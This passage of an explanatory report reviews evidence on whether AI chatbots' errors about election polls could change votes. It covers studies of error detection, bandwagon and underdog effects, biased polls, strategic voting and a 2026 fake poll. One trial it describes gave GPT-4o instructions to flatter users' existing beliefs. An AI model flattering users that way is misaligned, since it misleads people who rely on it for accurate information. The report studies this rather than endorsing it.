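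Some users say that AI answers changed their view of a politician. Of those who had asked AI about one, 10.1% told Yousefi and colleagues that their view became less favourable and 9.6% that it became more favourable. These changes are self-reported, and the answers behind them may have been correct. The similar percentages suggest that the changes largely cancel out across all politicians, but views of a particular politician could still have shifted mostly for the worse.

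### Do people notice errors?

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. But people can only report the errors they notice, and some of what they thought was inaccurate may have been true.

Whether voters notice an error depends on what they already know. Someone who has followed a senator for years may spot an invented scandal, but someone who asks about a county judge because the local paper hasn't covered the race has nothing to compare the answer with. An old poll figure is also hard to spot, because it was once correct and looks plausible.

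Voters could catch some of these errors by checking the answers, but there is little evidence on how often they do. The AI Security Institute asked people whether a chatbot's replies seemed accurate, but not whether they had looked anything up to confirm them. Many voters use chatbots to check what they have heard elsewhere, and they may see no reason to check the chatbot's answers.

Voters who check an answer's sources have a lot to read, because ChatGPT's answers in States United's tests contained about ten links on average. The links may also fail to support the answer. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which 37 to 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, relied on sources that did not support their claims. That study used general questions, not ones about elections.

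### What people believe after using a chatbot

Luettgau and colleagues tested beliefs directly in randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, on a seven-point scale. Half of the statements were true and half were false. Each person then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some people, also chosen at random, used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) for this research, and the others used a search engine. The ratings for the other two issues showed how much people's answers changed without research.

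Chatbot users and search users learned about the same amount. Research led people to agree more with true statements and less with false ones, compared with issues they hadn't researched. The improvement was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between the two groups was 0.02. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the two issues, and search users spent about 20. Research also moved opinions slightly in a progressive direction, by about the same amount in both groups.

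The study does not establish that chatbots and search are equally helpful. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The results are therefore compatible with chatbots being anywhere from a third less helpful than search to 50% more helpful.

Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge. For example, the researchers counted as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. Some scientists have claimed this, so a chatbot that said so would have lowered its user's score. Faults like this make it harder to detect a real difference between the tools.

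The other 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its normal instructions, instructions to flatter the user's existing beliefs, or instructions to argue for one side. Their knowledge changed by similar amounts in all three cases. However, the chatbot that argued for one side had instructions to use only accurate information, so the study did not test what happens when a chatbot argues from false claims.

The trials are good evidence that chatbots don't generally leave people misinformed about political issues. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a single wrong answer, because the researchers compared people by the tool they had used, not by whether its answers were right. If a chatbot corrects a false belief for 30 people in a hundred and gives a new one to 10 others, average knowledge rises, but those 10 are worse informed than before. If their false belief is about a candidate, some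 of them may vote differently.

The subjects were also easier than many election questions. A model can learn facts about prisons or migration in training, from years of reports, but poll figures and candidate lists change too quickly for that. The researchers note that they did not study the newest chatbots, which typically search the web.

Finally, participants had about nine minutes for each issue, enough to ask follow-up questions and run into a contradiction, but a voter who asks an AI assistant who is ahead may read only one sentence of the answer.

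## Do polls change whom people vote for?

Polls change some votes, but a single poll changes few. In experiments, a party gains a few percentage points at most when voters read that it is rising, and often nothing when they see only its current level of support. Some voters instead switch to a party that is behind. The largest effect comes from Brazil, where some people voted in 2018 after officials had begun to announce the results. A poll figure from an AI assistant is much weaker evidence of who will win than those early results, and other polls may contradict it.

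### Why popularity can win or lose votes

People have worried that polls change votes for about as long as modern polling has existed. In 1940 Walter Pierce, a US congressman who opposed opinion polls, repeated an estimate that one-fifth of all voters try to pick the winner.

One explanation for a bandwagon effect is conformity. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022) traces this idea to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people went along with the majority even when it was clearly wrong. Voters who know little about the candidates may also use a poll as a shortcut, assuming that the leader's supporters have good reasons for their choice. Others may enjoy being on the winning side. *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) adds that some voters may warm to the likely winner in advance so that the result disappoints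 them less.

The same poll can also reduce support for the leader, even when voters aren't acting strategically. People may feel sorry for a party that is behind, or think it deserves better. Former supporters may return to help it when it is doing badly, and some voters may back a smaller party because they don't want a large one to have too much power.

Most experiments measure only the net effect of these reactions. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Hvordan påvirkes vælgerne af meningsmålinger* (How opinion polls affect voters). Suppose a poll shows a party falling by two points, and 1% of its voters then desert it. There may still have been an underdog effect, because 3% might have left if voters had felt no sympathy for the party. Only the net effect matters for the election result, but a net effect near zero does not show that voters ignored the poll.

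Many voters can switch between leading and trailing parties with little change in either group's total share. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, asked 1,007 Polish voters for their choice a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and again just after it. Two parties led the polls throughout, with about 40% and 25%, while the other three each had 15% or less. Of the people who had intended to vote for a leading party, 14.4% switched to a trailing one, while 22.1% of those who had intended to vote for a trailing party switched to a leading one. In all, about one voter in six switched between the two groups, but the leading parties' combined share fell by only 1.3 points, from 64.1% to 62.8%.

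The researchers counted every such switch as a bandwagon or underdog effect, whether or not a poll had caused it. Some of these voters surely changed their minds because of a debate, a scandal or a conversation at home. The figures therefore show that switches in opposite directions can cancel out, but not how many of the switches polls caused.

### Who follows the leader and who resists

Lammers and colleagues also tested which voters switched. Before the election, participants took a 16-question quiz on Polish politics and answered questions about their motives. Those who did better on the quiz were less likely to move to a leading party, with about three more correct answers associated with 39% lower odds. Those who believed more strongly that everyone should get an equal share were more likely to move to a trailing party. A typical difference between people in this belief (one standard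 deviation) was associated with 55% higher odds. Wanting to belong to a group made almost no difference in either direction, which counts against the popular idea that people switch to leading parties to be among the winners.

A correlation in one election can't establish the cause, so Lammers and colleagues ran two experiments, with 202 people in the United States and 200 in the EU and UK. Participants imagined choosing a board member for an organisation, picked one of two candidates, and learned that either 90% or 10% of the other voters agreed with them. Some then imagined having forgotten a little about the election, while others imagined having come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Everyone then rated how likely they were to switch, from 1 to 7.

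Among Americans whose candidate was behind, those who imagined having forgotten details rated switching to the leader 4.02 on average, compared with 2.92 for those thinking about fairness. When their candidate was ahead, the forgetting group gave the lower average rating, 2.36 compared with 3.57 for the fairness group. The European differences were in the same directions, though the one among people whose candidate was ahead could have been due to chance.

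These experiments are weak evidence about real elections because the instructions practically told people in the fairness group to sympathise with the loser, and nobody had a stake in the imaginary board. The quiz result from Poland is more useful. It suggests a false lead would help a candidate most in contests that voters know little about, and some Americans already use chatbots for those minor races.

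Findings from other studies differ on who responds to polls. *Effects of poll reports on voter preferences* (Mehrabian, 1998) reports substantial effects in two experiments, among people whose initial preferences ranged from undecided to moderately strong. In Denmark, Dahlgaard and colleagues found no clear differences in response by age, sex, education or past vote. In Germany, Unkelbach and colleagues' data did not support their expectation that voters of lower social class would follow polls more closely. They had expected this because earlier research found that people of lower social class follow the majority more when choosing products.

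Polls can also influence people with strong party loyalty. *Partisans and a Social Theory of Poll Effects* describes a US survey experiment in which party supporters became less willing to back a candidate who was far behind. The paper's explanation is that losing reflects badly on a party's supporters, particularly when others know whom they support. In line with this, it singles out people who often talk about their vote.

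### A lead and a rise are different signals

Some of the disagreement arises because voters can learn from a poll both which party is ahead and which has gained since the last poll. Matthew Barnfield, a political scientist, calls a response to the first a static bandwagon effect and a response to the second a dynamic one. A party can lead while losing support, or rise from 4% to 8% with no chance of coming first. In countries where several parties share power, a small party that has doubled its support may look more like a winner than a large one that has stagnated.

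In *The Bandwagon Effect*, Barnfield found opposite results for polls that show a lead and polls that show growing support. In the 2020 US presidential election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Joe Biden led in their state became less likely to vote for him. In the 2017 British election, voters who saw polls suggesting that Labour was gaining support became more likely to vote Labour. Barnfield also found that people think parties gaining support are more likely to win, even when they are not leading.

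The contrast is suggestive, but the two results come from different countries, parties and years. Perhaps some of Biden's supporters thought he was safe, or Labour's campaign in 2017 gave people other reasons to support the party. Experiments that vary how polls are presented within a single country provide better evidence on the distinction.

### What people say after seeing a poll

In the largest of these, *Off the Fence, onto the Bandwagon*, Van Der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016) showed some of 23,421 Dutch voters results from real polls of the previous weeks and then asked how they intended to vote. The plain results made no difference. When the presentation emphasised that a party had grown, support for that party increased, although the researchers describe the effect as subtle. Undecided voters did not respond more than others.

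This null result deserves a lot of weight. The study had so many participants that even a small effect would have been fairly easy to detect, and it used real polls, so the parties' standings were plausible. But many participants had probably seen similar figures already, so they would have learned little from a correct poll. An AI assistant's wrong figure may surprise such people.

Dahlgaard and colleagues tested more striking news in an online survey of 3,011 Danes in January 2014. They randomly assigned four groups to read a short newspaper story about an invented poll and a fifth group to read nothing. In two of the stories, the Social Democrats, a large governing party with about 21% in real polls, had gained or lost five points. In the other two, the Conservatives, a small opposition party with about 4%, had gained or lost two points. Each story included a graph and comments from a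 professor of political science. Four political journalists had read the stories and agreed that a newspaper could have printed them.

Of the people who read no story, 18.1% said they would vote for the Social Democrats. This rose to 21.5% among those who read that the party was gaining and fell to 15.7% among those who read that it was losing. Support for the Conservatives was 2.7 points higher among those who read that the party was gaining than among those who read that it was losing. Dahlgaard and colleagues calculate that if every voter had reacted this way, the Social Democrats would have won ten more seats in parliament after a story about gains than after one about losses, and the Conservatives five more.

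The individual estimates are uncertain. Each group had about 570 usable answers, so the 95% interval for the Social Democrats' gap of nearly six points runs from roughly one point to ten. Taken separately, the gain of 3.4 points over the group that read nothing and the loss of 2.4 points could each be due to chance. When the researchers combined both parties, the gain stories had a statistically significant effect and the loss stories did not. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the results do not establish that good polls help more than bad ones hurt.

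The story reporting a gain also raised the Social Democrats' average rating by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a change this small could alter some votes in Denmark, where eight parties had seats in parliament and many voters could choose between close alternatives.

The Danish study cannot separate the effect of the poll from the effect of the story around it. People read a headline, saw a graph and learned what an expert thought, all pointing the same way. The researchers chose this design because newspapers rarely print a poll without comment, and other evidence suggests that the comment matters. During the German election campaign of 2013, researchers interviewed 1,064 people twice and matched their answers to the poll reports in the media they used. *How Anxiety and Enthusiasm Help Explain the Bandwagon Effect* (2017) concludes that polls affected the vote through the way the media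 presented them, and that part of the effect came through anxiety and enthusiasm.

AI assistants also add commentary to poll figures. When Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler at 6.7% in 2023, it added that the party had clearly lost support after a scandal. That answer resembles the Danish story about a party losing support. An answer that only gives figures, such as "Party A 31%, Party B 28%", is closer to the plain results that had no effect in the Netherlands. An outdated figure can resemble either, depending on what the voter remembers. If a voter saw last week that a candidate had 36%, an answer of 18% looks like a collapse, even if the assistant doesn't mention a trend.

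Experiments on policies show how the effect might vary with the size of an error. In late 2011, researchers asked 234 Americans how likely they were to vote for proposals on free trade agreements, a reduction of troops in Afghanistan and public financing of elections. They then told each person that support for the proposal was at a random level between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised people's own support by about eight points. If the relationship is linear, a poll that is five points too high would raise people's own support by about 0.7 points.

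The effect varied widely between the proposals. It was 13.5 points for free trade, on which the parties were not clearly divided and many people had no firm view. For the other two, it was 6.3 and 3.5 points, neither statistically significant. The effect was smallest among people with strong opinions. Most voters have firmer views about parties than about free trade agreements, so polls should have a smaller effect on a contest between two major parties. Primaries and non-partisan local races may be more like free trade.

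Small effects could add up if each poll moved a few people and the next poll then reported the higher figure. *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations* (Farjam, 2021) describes an earlier online experiment designed to look for this kind of feedback. Participants saw how previous participants had answered, and the figures updated as more people took part. Opinions did not shift, either at the start or over time.

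### Votes that cost something

Hypothetical votes have no consequences, but in Farjam's own experiment, votes decided how $1,200 would be divided among real organisations. On 15 and 16 November 2018, 1,113 people in the United States voted on four issues, choosing among three organisations for each. On the environment, for example, they could support Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation or the Heartland Institute, which denies climate change. Only some participants saw a poll before they voted. Farjam also varied the rules for dividing the money. In some groups the winner took all of it, and in others the organisations shared it, with or without a minimum share of the vote needed to receive any.

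The most popular option gained 7% on average when participants saw a poll, at the expense of both other options. The size of the gain did not depend on the issue or on the voting rules. If strategic voting had caused most of the gain, it should have been larger under rules where votes for a small organisation could be wasted. Turnout can't explain the gain either, because participants had to vote to receive their $2 payment and only two dropped out.

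Farjam writes that votes for the leading option "increased on average by 7%", but also that the option received an additional 7% of the votes. Read literally, the first would mean a gain of 3.5 percentage points for an option that started with half the votes, and the second would mean a gain of seven points. A seven-point gain would be larger than either of the Danish effects.

The experiment shows that popularity can attract votes with real consequences, but it probably overstates how many people would change their vote for a president. The participants were doing a paid online task that took 12 minutes on average. Many probably had no settled preference between, say, two conservation groups, and they had not spent weeks hearing arguments for each. The money also went to organisations they might never hear of again.

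### Voters who already knew the result

In some elections, some people have voted after learning how everyone else voted. These natural experiments involve real ballots, but those voters had much stronger information than a poll provides.

For decades, some French voters could learn the likely result of an election before they voted. French law forbids publishing exit polls until the last mainland polling stations close at eight on Sunday evening. Television channels then announce very accurate estimates based on large exit polls and early counts. Because of the time difference, people in France's western overseas territories could still vote at that point. A 2005 reform moved their vote to Saturday, so they now vote without knowing the result.

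Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories before and after the reform with places where the reform had not changed what voters knew. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between the territories and the mainland, and of national changes that affected everyone. Knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner.

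Farjam points out that the fall in turnout makes the second finding hard to interpret. Suppose 70 of every 100 registered voters would normally vote, 35 for each of two candidates. If 11 supporters of the losing candidate stay at home, the winner gets 35 of the remaining 59 votes, and the winner's share rises from 50% to 59% without anyone changing sides. This is an extreme case, since some of the winner's supporters would stay at home too, but even a moderate difference in turnout between the two sides could look like a bandwagon effect.

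Brazil's 2018 presidential election offers better evidence that people switched. New fingerprint equipment for identifying voters caused unpredictable faults and delays, so some people were still voting when officials began to announce the count. In *Casting Ballots When Knowing Results*, Araújo and Gatto (2022) compared places where this happened with places where voting had ended before the announcement. They estimate that the announcement lowered the expected loser's vote by about 12 points, and they attribute this to people switching to the frontrunner.

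Their checks rule out several other explanations. The places with late voting had not been more favourable to the frontrunner in 2014. Long queues alone don't explain the effect, because it appeared only where people were still voting after the results came out. Strategic voting is also unlikely to be the cause, because the election included a run-off between only two candidates.

Twelve points is far more than any of the survey experiments on party choice found. One reason may be that a partial official count leaves less doubt than a poll. Once voters learn that the contest is practically over, they can join the winning side without affecting the result, and the loser's supporters have little reason to stay loyal. Voters who see a poll a week before an election may still think that it is wrong or that the campaign will change the result. An AI assistant could create a situation similar to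 the partial count by giving a false result on election day, but an ordinary mistake about a poll does not.

California required some small precincts to vote entirely by post in the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, so many people there voted early. Morton and colleagues cite research by Meredith and Malhotra, who found that candidates who had dropped out before election day got larger shares of the vote in these precincts. Barack Obama, whom Morton and colleagues describe as the frontrunner at the time, got a smaller share. This is compatible with a bandwagon effect among people who voted later, but they also had more time to learn about Obama, so his standing in the polls may not have been the reason.

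Evidence from India suggests the opposite effect. Indian states banned the publication of polls at different times, so Chatterjee and Kamal (2021) could compare elections with and without them. Lammers and colleagues report that trailing parties had more support where voters could see polls, which is consistent with an underdog effect. The Brazilian figure may therefore not be typical. Real elections have produced both effects, and the direction may depend on the country or on whether people learn a forecast or a result.

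Daily surveys during campaigns show what happens in ordinary conditions. Unkelbach and colleagues used interviews with 7,068 Germans over the 55 days before the 2021 federal election. They matched each day's answers with the polls published the day before and tested each party separately. The campaign suited this test because the polls moved a lot, and in August the Social Democrats overtook the Christian Democrats for the first time in almost 15 years.

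Unkelbach and colleagues found no sign that people followed the polls for five of the six parties. The exception was the Social Democrats, whose poll figures were related to voting intentions the next day. Their rise in the polls may have attracted more voters, but good news for the party could also have raised both the published polls and the answers in the survey. The survey had about 130 interviews a day, so the method would also miss small effects, particularly for small parties.

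Earlier German research shows that such findings can be fragile. One group of researchers used daily surveys from the 2005 election and found that polls influenced the vote. Other researchers later analysed data from the same campaign with a different statistical method and a different selection of polls. They found that polls influenced only whether people intended to vote and which coalition they expected.

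### Why the published effects are probably too large

Almost all the experiments measured people's choices minutes after showing them a single poll. In Denmark, participants had to stay on the story's page for at least 30 seconds, and 89% of those who read a story could later identify what it had reported. A voter who glances at an AI answer may pay less attention and forget the figure before election day. None of these experiments tested whether the effect lasted even until the next morning.

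Voters also see polls from other sources. Danish newspapers published 358 articles that mentioned polls during the 2011 campaign, and about 70% of Germans reported noticing polls just before the 2013 election. A voter who has seen ten polls with a party at around 20% has good reason to discount an assistant's figure of 15%. In a local race with one or two polls, the assistant's answer may be the only figure the voter sees. The discount should therefore be much larger in national elections than in obscure ones.

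Stated intentions are an imperfect guide to votes too. Telling a survey that one would support a rising party is easier than abandoning a party one has supported for years. Some participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. When people describe their own motives, however, they can understate the influence of polls. Lammers and colleagues note that people who follow the majority are likely to give themselves a more respectable reason. After a Dutch parliamentary election, the television programme EenVandaag asked voters what had decided their choice. Only 2% named the party's standing in the polls, compared with 39% who named its position on issues they cared about. But 16% named the party's chance of joining the government, which they could hardly have judged without polls.

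Pooling the studies does not remove these problems. Dahlgaard and colleagues summarise a review in which Sibylle Hardmeier (2008) found statistically significant bandwagon effects in 42 of 45 tests. She also found that 14 of 17 studies supported an underdog effect, which was on average about a third as large as the bandwagon effect. The average bandwagon effect was modest, and it combines studies of sympathy for parties with studies of votes, from very different political systems.

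A success rate of 42 out of 45 is suspiciously high. Modest effects are hard to detect, and many of the older studies had small samples. Even if every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 36 of the 45 should have found one. The Danish experiment had 3,011 participants, more than most, but only one or two of its four stories had a clearly different result from reading nothing, depending on the statistical test. The most likely explanation is that researchers and journals left many failed tests unpublished, or that researchers reported whichever of several measures had worked. Either practice makes the average effect look larger than it is.

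For this reason, the recent null results from the Netherlands and Germany should get more weight than their number alone would justify. They come from large samples, and in the German case the researchers registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking result.

### The effect of one poll on one voter

The table brings together the main estimates. A plus sign means a gain for the party or option that the information favoured.

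| Source | Who took part | What they learned | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | 23,421 Dutch voters | Plain results of real polls | None found |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | Same survey | Polls with emphasis on a party's growth | Small gain |
| Dahlgaard and colleagues | 3,011 Danish voters | News story: large party up five points | +3.4 points |
| Dahlgaard and colleagues | Same survey | News story: large party down five points | −2.4 points |
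| Farjam | 1,113 people in the US | Poll before a vote on real money | +7% for the leading option |
| Barnfield | US voters, 2020 | Polls with Biden ahead in their state | Less likely to vote for Biden |
| Barnfield | UK voters, 2017 | Polls with Labour growing | More likely to vote Labour |
| Unkelbach and colleagues | 7,068 Germans, 2021 | Polls published the day before | None found for five of six parties |
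| Araújo and Gatto | Late voters in Brazil, 2018 | Official results | About −12 points for the expected loser |

To estimate the effect of an AI error, we need to compare voters who get the wrong figure with voters who get the right one. The two Danish stories about the Social Democrats gave poll figures ten points apart, and readers' voting intentions differed by 5.7 points. If the effect is proportional, a five-point error would move the vote by almost three points. The two stories about the Conservatives were four points apart, and voting intentions differed by 2.7 points, which is a similar rate. The American policy experiment suggests a much smaller effect, about 0.7 points for a five-point error. The Dutch result for plain figures suggests an effect close to zero.

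A reasonable estimate of the effect of one poll that is wrong by about five points is therefore 0 to 3 percentage points, with a best guess of 1 point. If a hundred people read and believed the wrong figure, up to three more of them would vote for the party whose support it overstated than if they had read the correct figure. The upper end assumes that the Danish effect lasts until election day and that no other poll weakens it. The range is a judgement based on studies that differ in many ways, and the true effect could lie outside it in an unusual race.

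The upper half of the range applies to answers that describe a surge or a collapse, especially in contests with few other polls. When an answer gives only a figure for a national race that voters have followed for months, an effect of zero to one point is more realistic. The direction of the effect is also less certain, because a false lead may push some voters to the other side. Most errors in AI answers about polls are probably smaller than five points and should move proportionally fewer votes. The range also excludes strategic voting, which can make the effect of a wrong figure much larger.

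## What happens when the poll figure is false?

Voters partly discount false polls but still act on them. In laboratory elections, a candidate gained 6 to 16 percentage points when people saw only that candidate's best polls. The 6-point gain came from people who knew about the bias. A false poll does the most damage when it changes which candidates seem able to win. Supporters may then abandon the stronger challenger or a small party that would have won seats. Other polls and party loyalty limit the damage in national races, but much less so in primaries and local contests.

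### Elections with biased polls

In *Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues held laboratory elections with 375 participants at British universities. After three practice rounds, groups of 15 voted in 15 elections for real money. Each election had two imaginary candidates, K and J. Each voter earned 100 points, minus five for each step between the voter and the winner on a left–right scale, plus the winner's quality, a random number from 1 to 120.

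Everyone knew where the candidates stood on the scale, but only seven of the 15 voters knew the candidates' quality. Before each election, five polls each recorded how four randomly chosen voters planned to vote. The polls were useful to the eight voters who didn't know the candidates' quality, because if voters close to J on the scale planned to vote for K, then K was probably the better candidate.

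The researchers showed some groups only the two polls with the most support for K. Every figure was genuine, so the bias came entirely from the selection. An AI assistant could produce a similar bias if its search returned only a candidate's best polls.

| Experiment | Comparison group saw | Did the biased group know? | Gain in K's vote | Elections won by K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All five polls | No | 16 points | 80%, up from 60% |
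| Second | Two polls chosen at random | No | 8.6 points | 73%, up from 62% |
| Third | All five polls | Yes | 6.1 points | 64%, up from 57% |

In the third experiment, the instructions explained how the researchers selected the polls and gave an example. K still gained votes, although the increase in the number of elections K won could be due to chance. The polls these participants saw put K at 74.5% on average, against 59.7% in the comparison groups. Participants predicted 68.7% for K, who received about 65.5%. People who knew about the bias therefore corrected for only part of it.

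Those polls overstated K's support by about 15 points and raised K's vote by about six points, or 0.4 points for each point of error. At that rate, a poll that is five points too high would add two points to a candidate's vote, which is within the range of 0 to 3 points that survey experiments suggest.

Some voters followed the biased polls even though they knew which candidate would pay them more. In the first experiment, informed voters chose K against their interest in 8.6% of their decisions when they saw all the polls, and in 19.8% when they saw only K's best ones. Among those who knew about the bias, the figure rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%. A warning may therefore stop people from switching to an apparent winner, but it doesn't give uninformed voters the information they lack.

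It is unclear how much the warning helped overall. The biased groups in the first two experiments had the same instructions and the same kind of polls, yet K averaged 75% of the vote in one and 69% in the other. So chance differences between groups can be as large as the whole effect in the third experiment. Participants also saw the true result after every election, but Boukouras and colleagues found little evidence that they learned to discount the polls. Some political scientists had predicted that voters who knew about the bias would turn against K, but they did not.

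These elections probably exaggerate how much voters rely on polls. No voter had an existing loyalty to K or J, and for eight of the 15 voters the polls were the only information about the candidates' quality. *Do Polls Reflect Opinions or Do Opinions Reflect Polls* (Morwitz and Pluzinski, 1996) reports experiments with real candidates, conducted during the 1992 US presidential election and the 1993 New York mayoral election. The experiments were based on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and try to reconcile them. A voter who wants one candidate and learns that the other is ahead can resolve the conflict by expecting the preferred candidate to lose or by switching to the other.

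Morwitz and Pluzinski found that polls changed some people's expectations, changed other people's votes, and had no effect on the rest. The reaction depended on who people had expected to win and who they had intended to vote for. The same wrong answer from an AI assistant could therefore change one voter's vote and only disappoint another voter.

### How a wrong ranking can split a majority

When voters have a reason to vote strategically, an error can matter a great deal if it changes the order of the candidates.

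Suppose 10,000 people vote in another mayoral race, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Hart is the favourite of 4,000 voters, Ruiz of 3,400 and Cole of 2,600. Ruiz's and Cole's supporters all like Hart least. If everyone votes for their favourite, Hart wins, even though 60% of voters would prefer either of the other candidates.

A correct poll shows Cole's supporters that Ruiz has the better chance of beating Hart. Suppose a quarter of them, or 650 people, switch to Ruiz. Ruiz then wins by 50 votes.

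Now suppose an AI assistant swaps the figures for Ruiz and Cole, and one voter in ten sees the answer and believes it. These voters include 260 Cole supporters, who now think Cole is the stronger challenger. The 65 who would have switched to Ruiz stay with Cole. They also include 340 Ruiz supporters, and a quarter of those, 85 people, switch to Cole to stop Hart. Ruiz loses 150 votes in total, and Hart wins by 100.

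| What voters know | Hart | Ruiz | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poll, everyone votes for their favourite | 4,000 | 3,400 | 2,600 |
| Everyone sees the correct ranking | 4,000 | 4,050 | 1,950 |
| One in ten sees the wrong ranking | 4,000 | 3,900 | 2,100 |

The numbers are invented, but the amount of strategic voting is plausible. *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting* (Meffert and Gschwend, 2011) reports that strategic voters typically make up 5 to 15% of the electorate, and the 650 people who switch after the correct poll are 6.5%. Ruiz gets one fewer vote for every four Ruiz or Cole supporters who believe the error. That is far more than the best guess for a five-point error without strategic voting, which is one vote in a hundred. An answer that put Ruiz at 31% and Cole at 28% would also be wrong, but it would keep Ruiz ahead of Cole and give Ruiz's supporters little reason to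 switch.

Laboratory elections confirm that polls can help a divided majority unite. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) describes elections with 14 voters each. Four voters earned most if candidate A won, four if B won and six if C won. The supporters of A and B, who together formed the majority, received $1.20 if their favourite won, 90 cents if the majority's other candidate won and 20 cents if C won. If everyone voted for their favourite, C would win with six votes, against four each for A and B. Participants voted 24 times, in groups that changed each time. Some took part in a poll before each vote, and others had no poll.

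Without polls, the supporters of A and B had no good way to agree on one candidate. Excluding a few abstentions and votes for C, 57% of their votes went to their own favourite and 43% to the other majority candidate. If they chose independently at those rates, C would win about four elections in five. With polls, both groups tended to unite behind whichever of A and B was ahead, and C won significantly less often. In the 11 of 48 elections where the poll showed A and B tied, about 70% of these supporters' votes went to their own favourite.

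The majority candidate listed first in the poll and on the ballot usually won. List position is unrelated to which candidate is better, so a signal can unite voters without being informative, as long as they all see it and expect others to follow it. If every voter saw the same false poll, the majority could therefore still defeat C, though perhaps with the less popular of its two candidates.

An assistant's error is more likely to split the majority because it reaches only some voters. In the example with Hart, most of the switching voters unite behind Ruiz, while those who got the wrong answer move to Cole. If everyone had believed the wrong ranking and a quarter of Ruiz's supporters had switched, Cole would have received 3,450 votes, still too few to win.

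Even correct polls don't always prevent a split vote. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996) reports a later series of laboratory elections in which the candidate who would lose a two-way race against either opponent still won occasionally.

Theories differ on how many supporters a trailing candidate loses. In Rietz's analysis in *Three-way Experimental Election Results*, every majority voter backs the same candidate when one seems strong and the other weak. Myatt (2007) predicts that only some supporters desert the trailing challenger, and argues that this matches real elections better. In Myatt's theory, how many voters switch depends partly on how precise their information is. A confident AI answer with an exact percentage could therefore lead more people to switch than a vague one, even if the percentage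 is wrong.

### Parties near an electoral threshold

If parties need 5% of the vote to win seats, supporters of a party that actually has 6% may leave it when an assistant reports 4%. If the party has 4% and the assistant reports 6%, supporters who would have switched to a party with a chance of winning seats may stay and get no representation.

A figure near the threshold can also bring a party new votes. In Germany, supporters of a large party sometimes vote for its smaller coalition partner to make sure it gets into parliament. Germans call this a rental vote (*Leihstimme*). If Bavarians believed Bing Chat's 4% for the Freie Wähler, some of the party's supporters might have abandoned it, while some supporters of its larger coalition partner might have voted for it.

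Meffert and Gschwend tested these reactions with invented polls in January 2006, about two months before elections in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate. Their analysis covers 200 students who were eligible to vote in German elections. Participants ranked five real parties, then read about the campaign on a computer, which showed 90 headlines over a series of screens. After two screens, everyone saw the results of an invented poll, and five of the 90 articles repeated them.

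The invented polls showed different levels of support for each participant's favourite small party. In one version, it had a safe 10%. In another, all three small parties had about 7%. In the third, supporters of a large party saw it at 5%, where it might need rental votes, and its own supporters saw it at 4%. The figures were believable because the experiment took place before the media had begun to report much about the state polls.

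Participants took the figures into account, but with some wishful thinking. When the poll put their favourite small party at 10%, they predicted 9.8% on average. When it put the party at 4%, they predicted 6.4%, enough to enter parliament. They did recognise that the party might not get in, since the lower end of their predicted range averaged 4.1%.

The polls had little visible effect on people's votes. Overall, 24% voted for a party other than their favourite. The share was 23.7% among people whose poll gave them a reason to vote strategically and 24.6% among the others. Only ten people mentioned polls or the parties' chances as a reason for choosing another party. All ten had seen a poll that gave them a reason to vote strategically, and they made up 7.4% of that group.

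This is evidence against a large, automatic reaction to a figure of 4%, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. With only 200 participants, the true difference in desertion between the two groups could be more than ten points in either direction. The totals also combine people who left a small party with people who lent it a vote. These moves have opposite effects on the party's result, so the overall desertion rate doesn't show whether small parties gained or lost.

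People's votes were more closely related to their beliefs about their party's chances than to the poll. Those who agreed most strongly that their favourite party had no chance were up to 40 percentage points more likely to choose another. The belief may have caused some of them to switch, but others may have decided to switch first and then used the party's chances to justify it.

The researchers also varied whether politicians from the two preferred parties spoke in favour of governing together. In some of the invented headlines, the small party appealed for rental votes. These messages had no clear direct effect on the vote. People who noticed a planned coalition were up to eight points more likely to desert their favourite party, but this result was marginally significant. Meffert and Gschwend argue that such voters follow their party's advice rather than calculate for themselves. If so,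 a correct message from a party could outweigh an assistant's wrong poll figure, at least among the party's loyal supporters.

A false figure below the threshold might also lose a party votes from people who don't worry about wasting their vote. According to research that Unkelbach and colleagues summarise, clearing the threshold can help make a party look like a winner in a proportional system. If an assistant wrongly reports the party at 4%, the party loses that sign of success.

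### A fake poll in Los Angeles

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published made-up polls on the races for Los Angeles mayor and Nevada governor, and on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, report that the Los Angeles poll gave Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points over Nithya Raman. The Bass campaign shared it on social media as evidence that it was "gaining momentum". According to Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026), the poll also deceived the California Post and several local television and radio stations. Within days, the firm admitted the results were fake and called the project a "social experiment".

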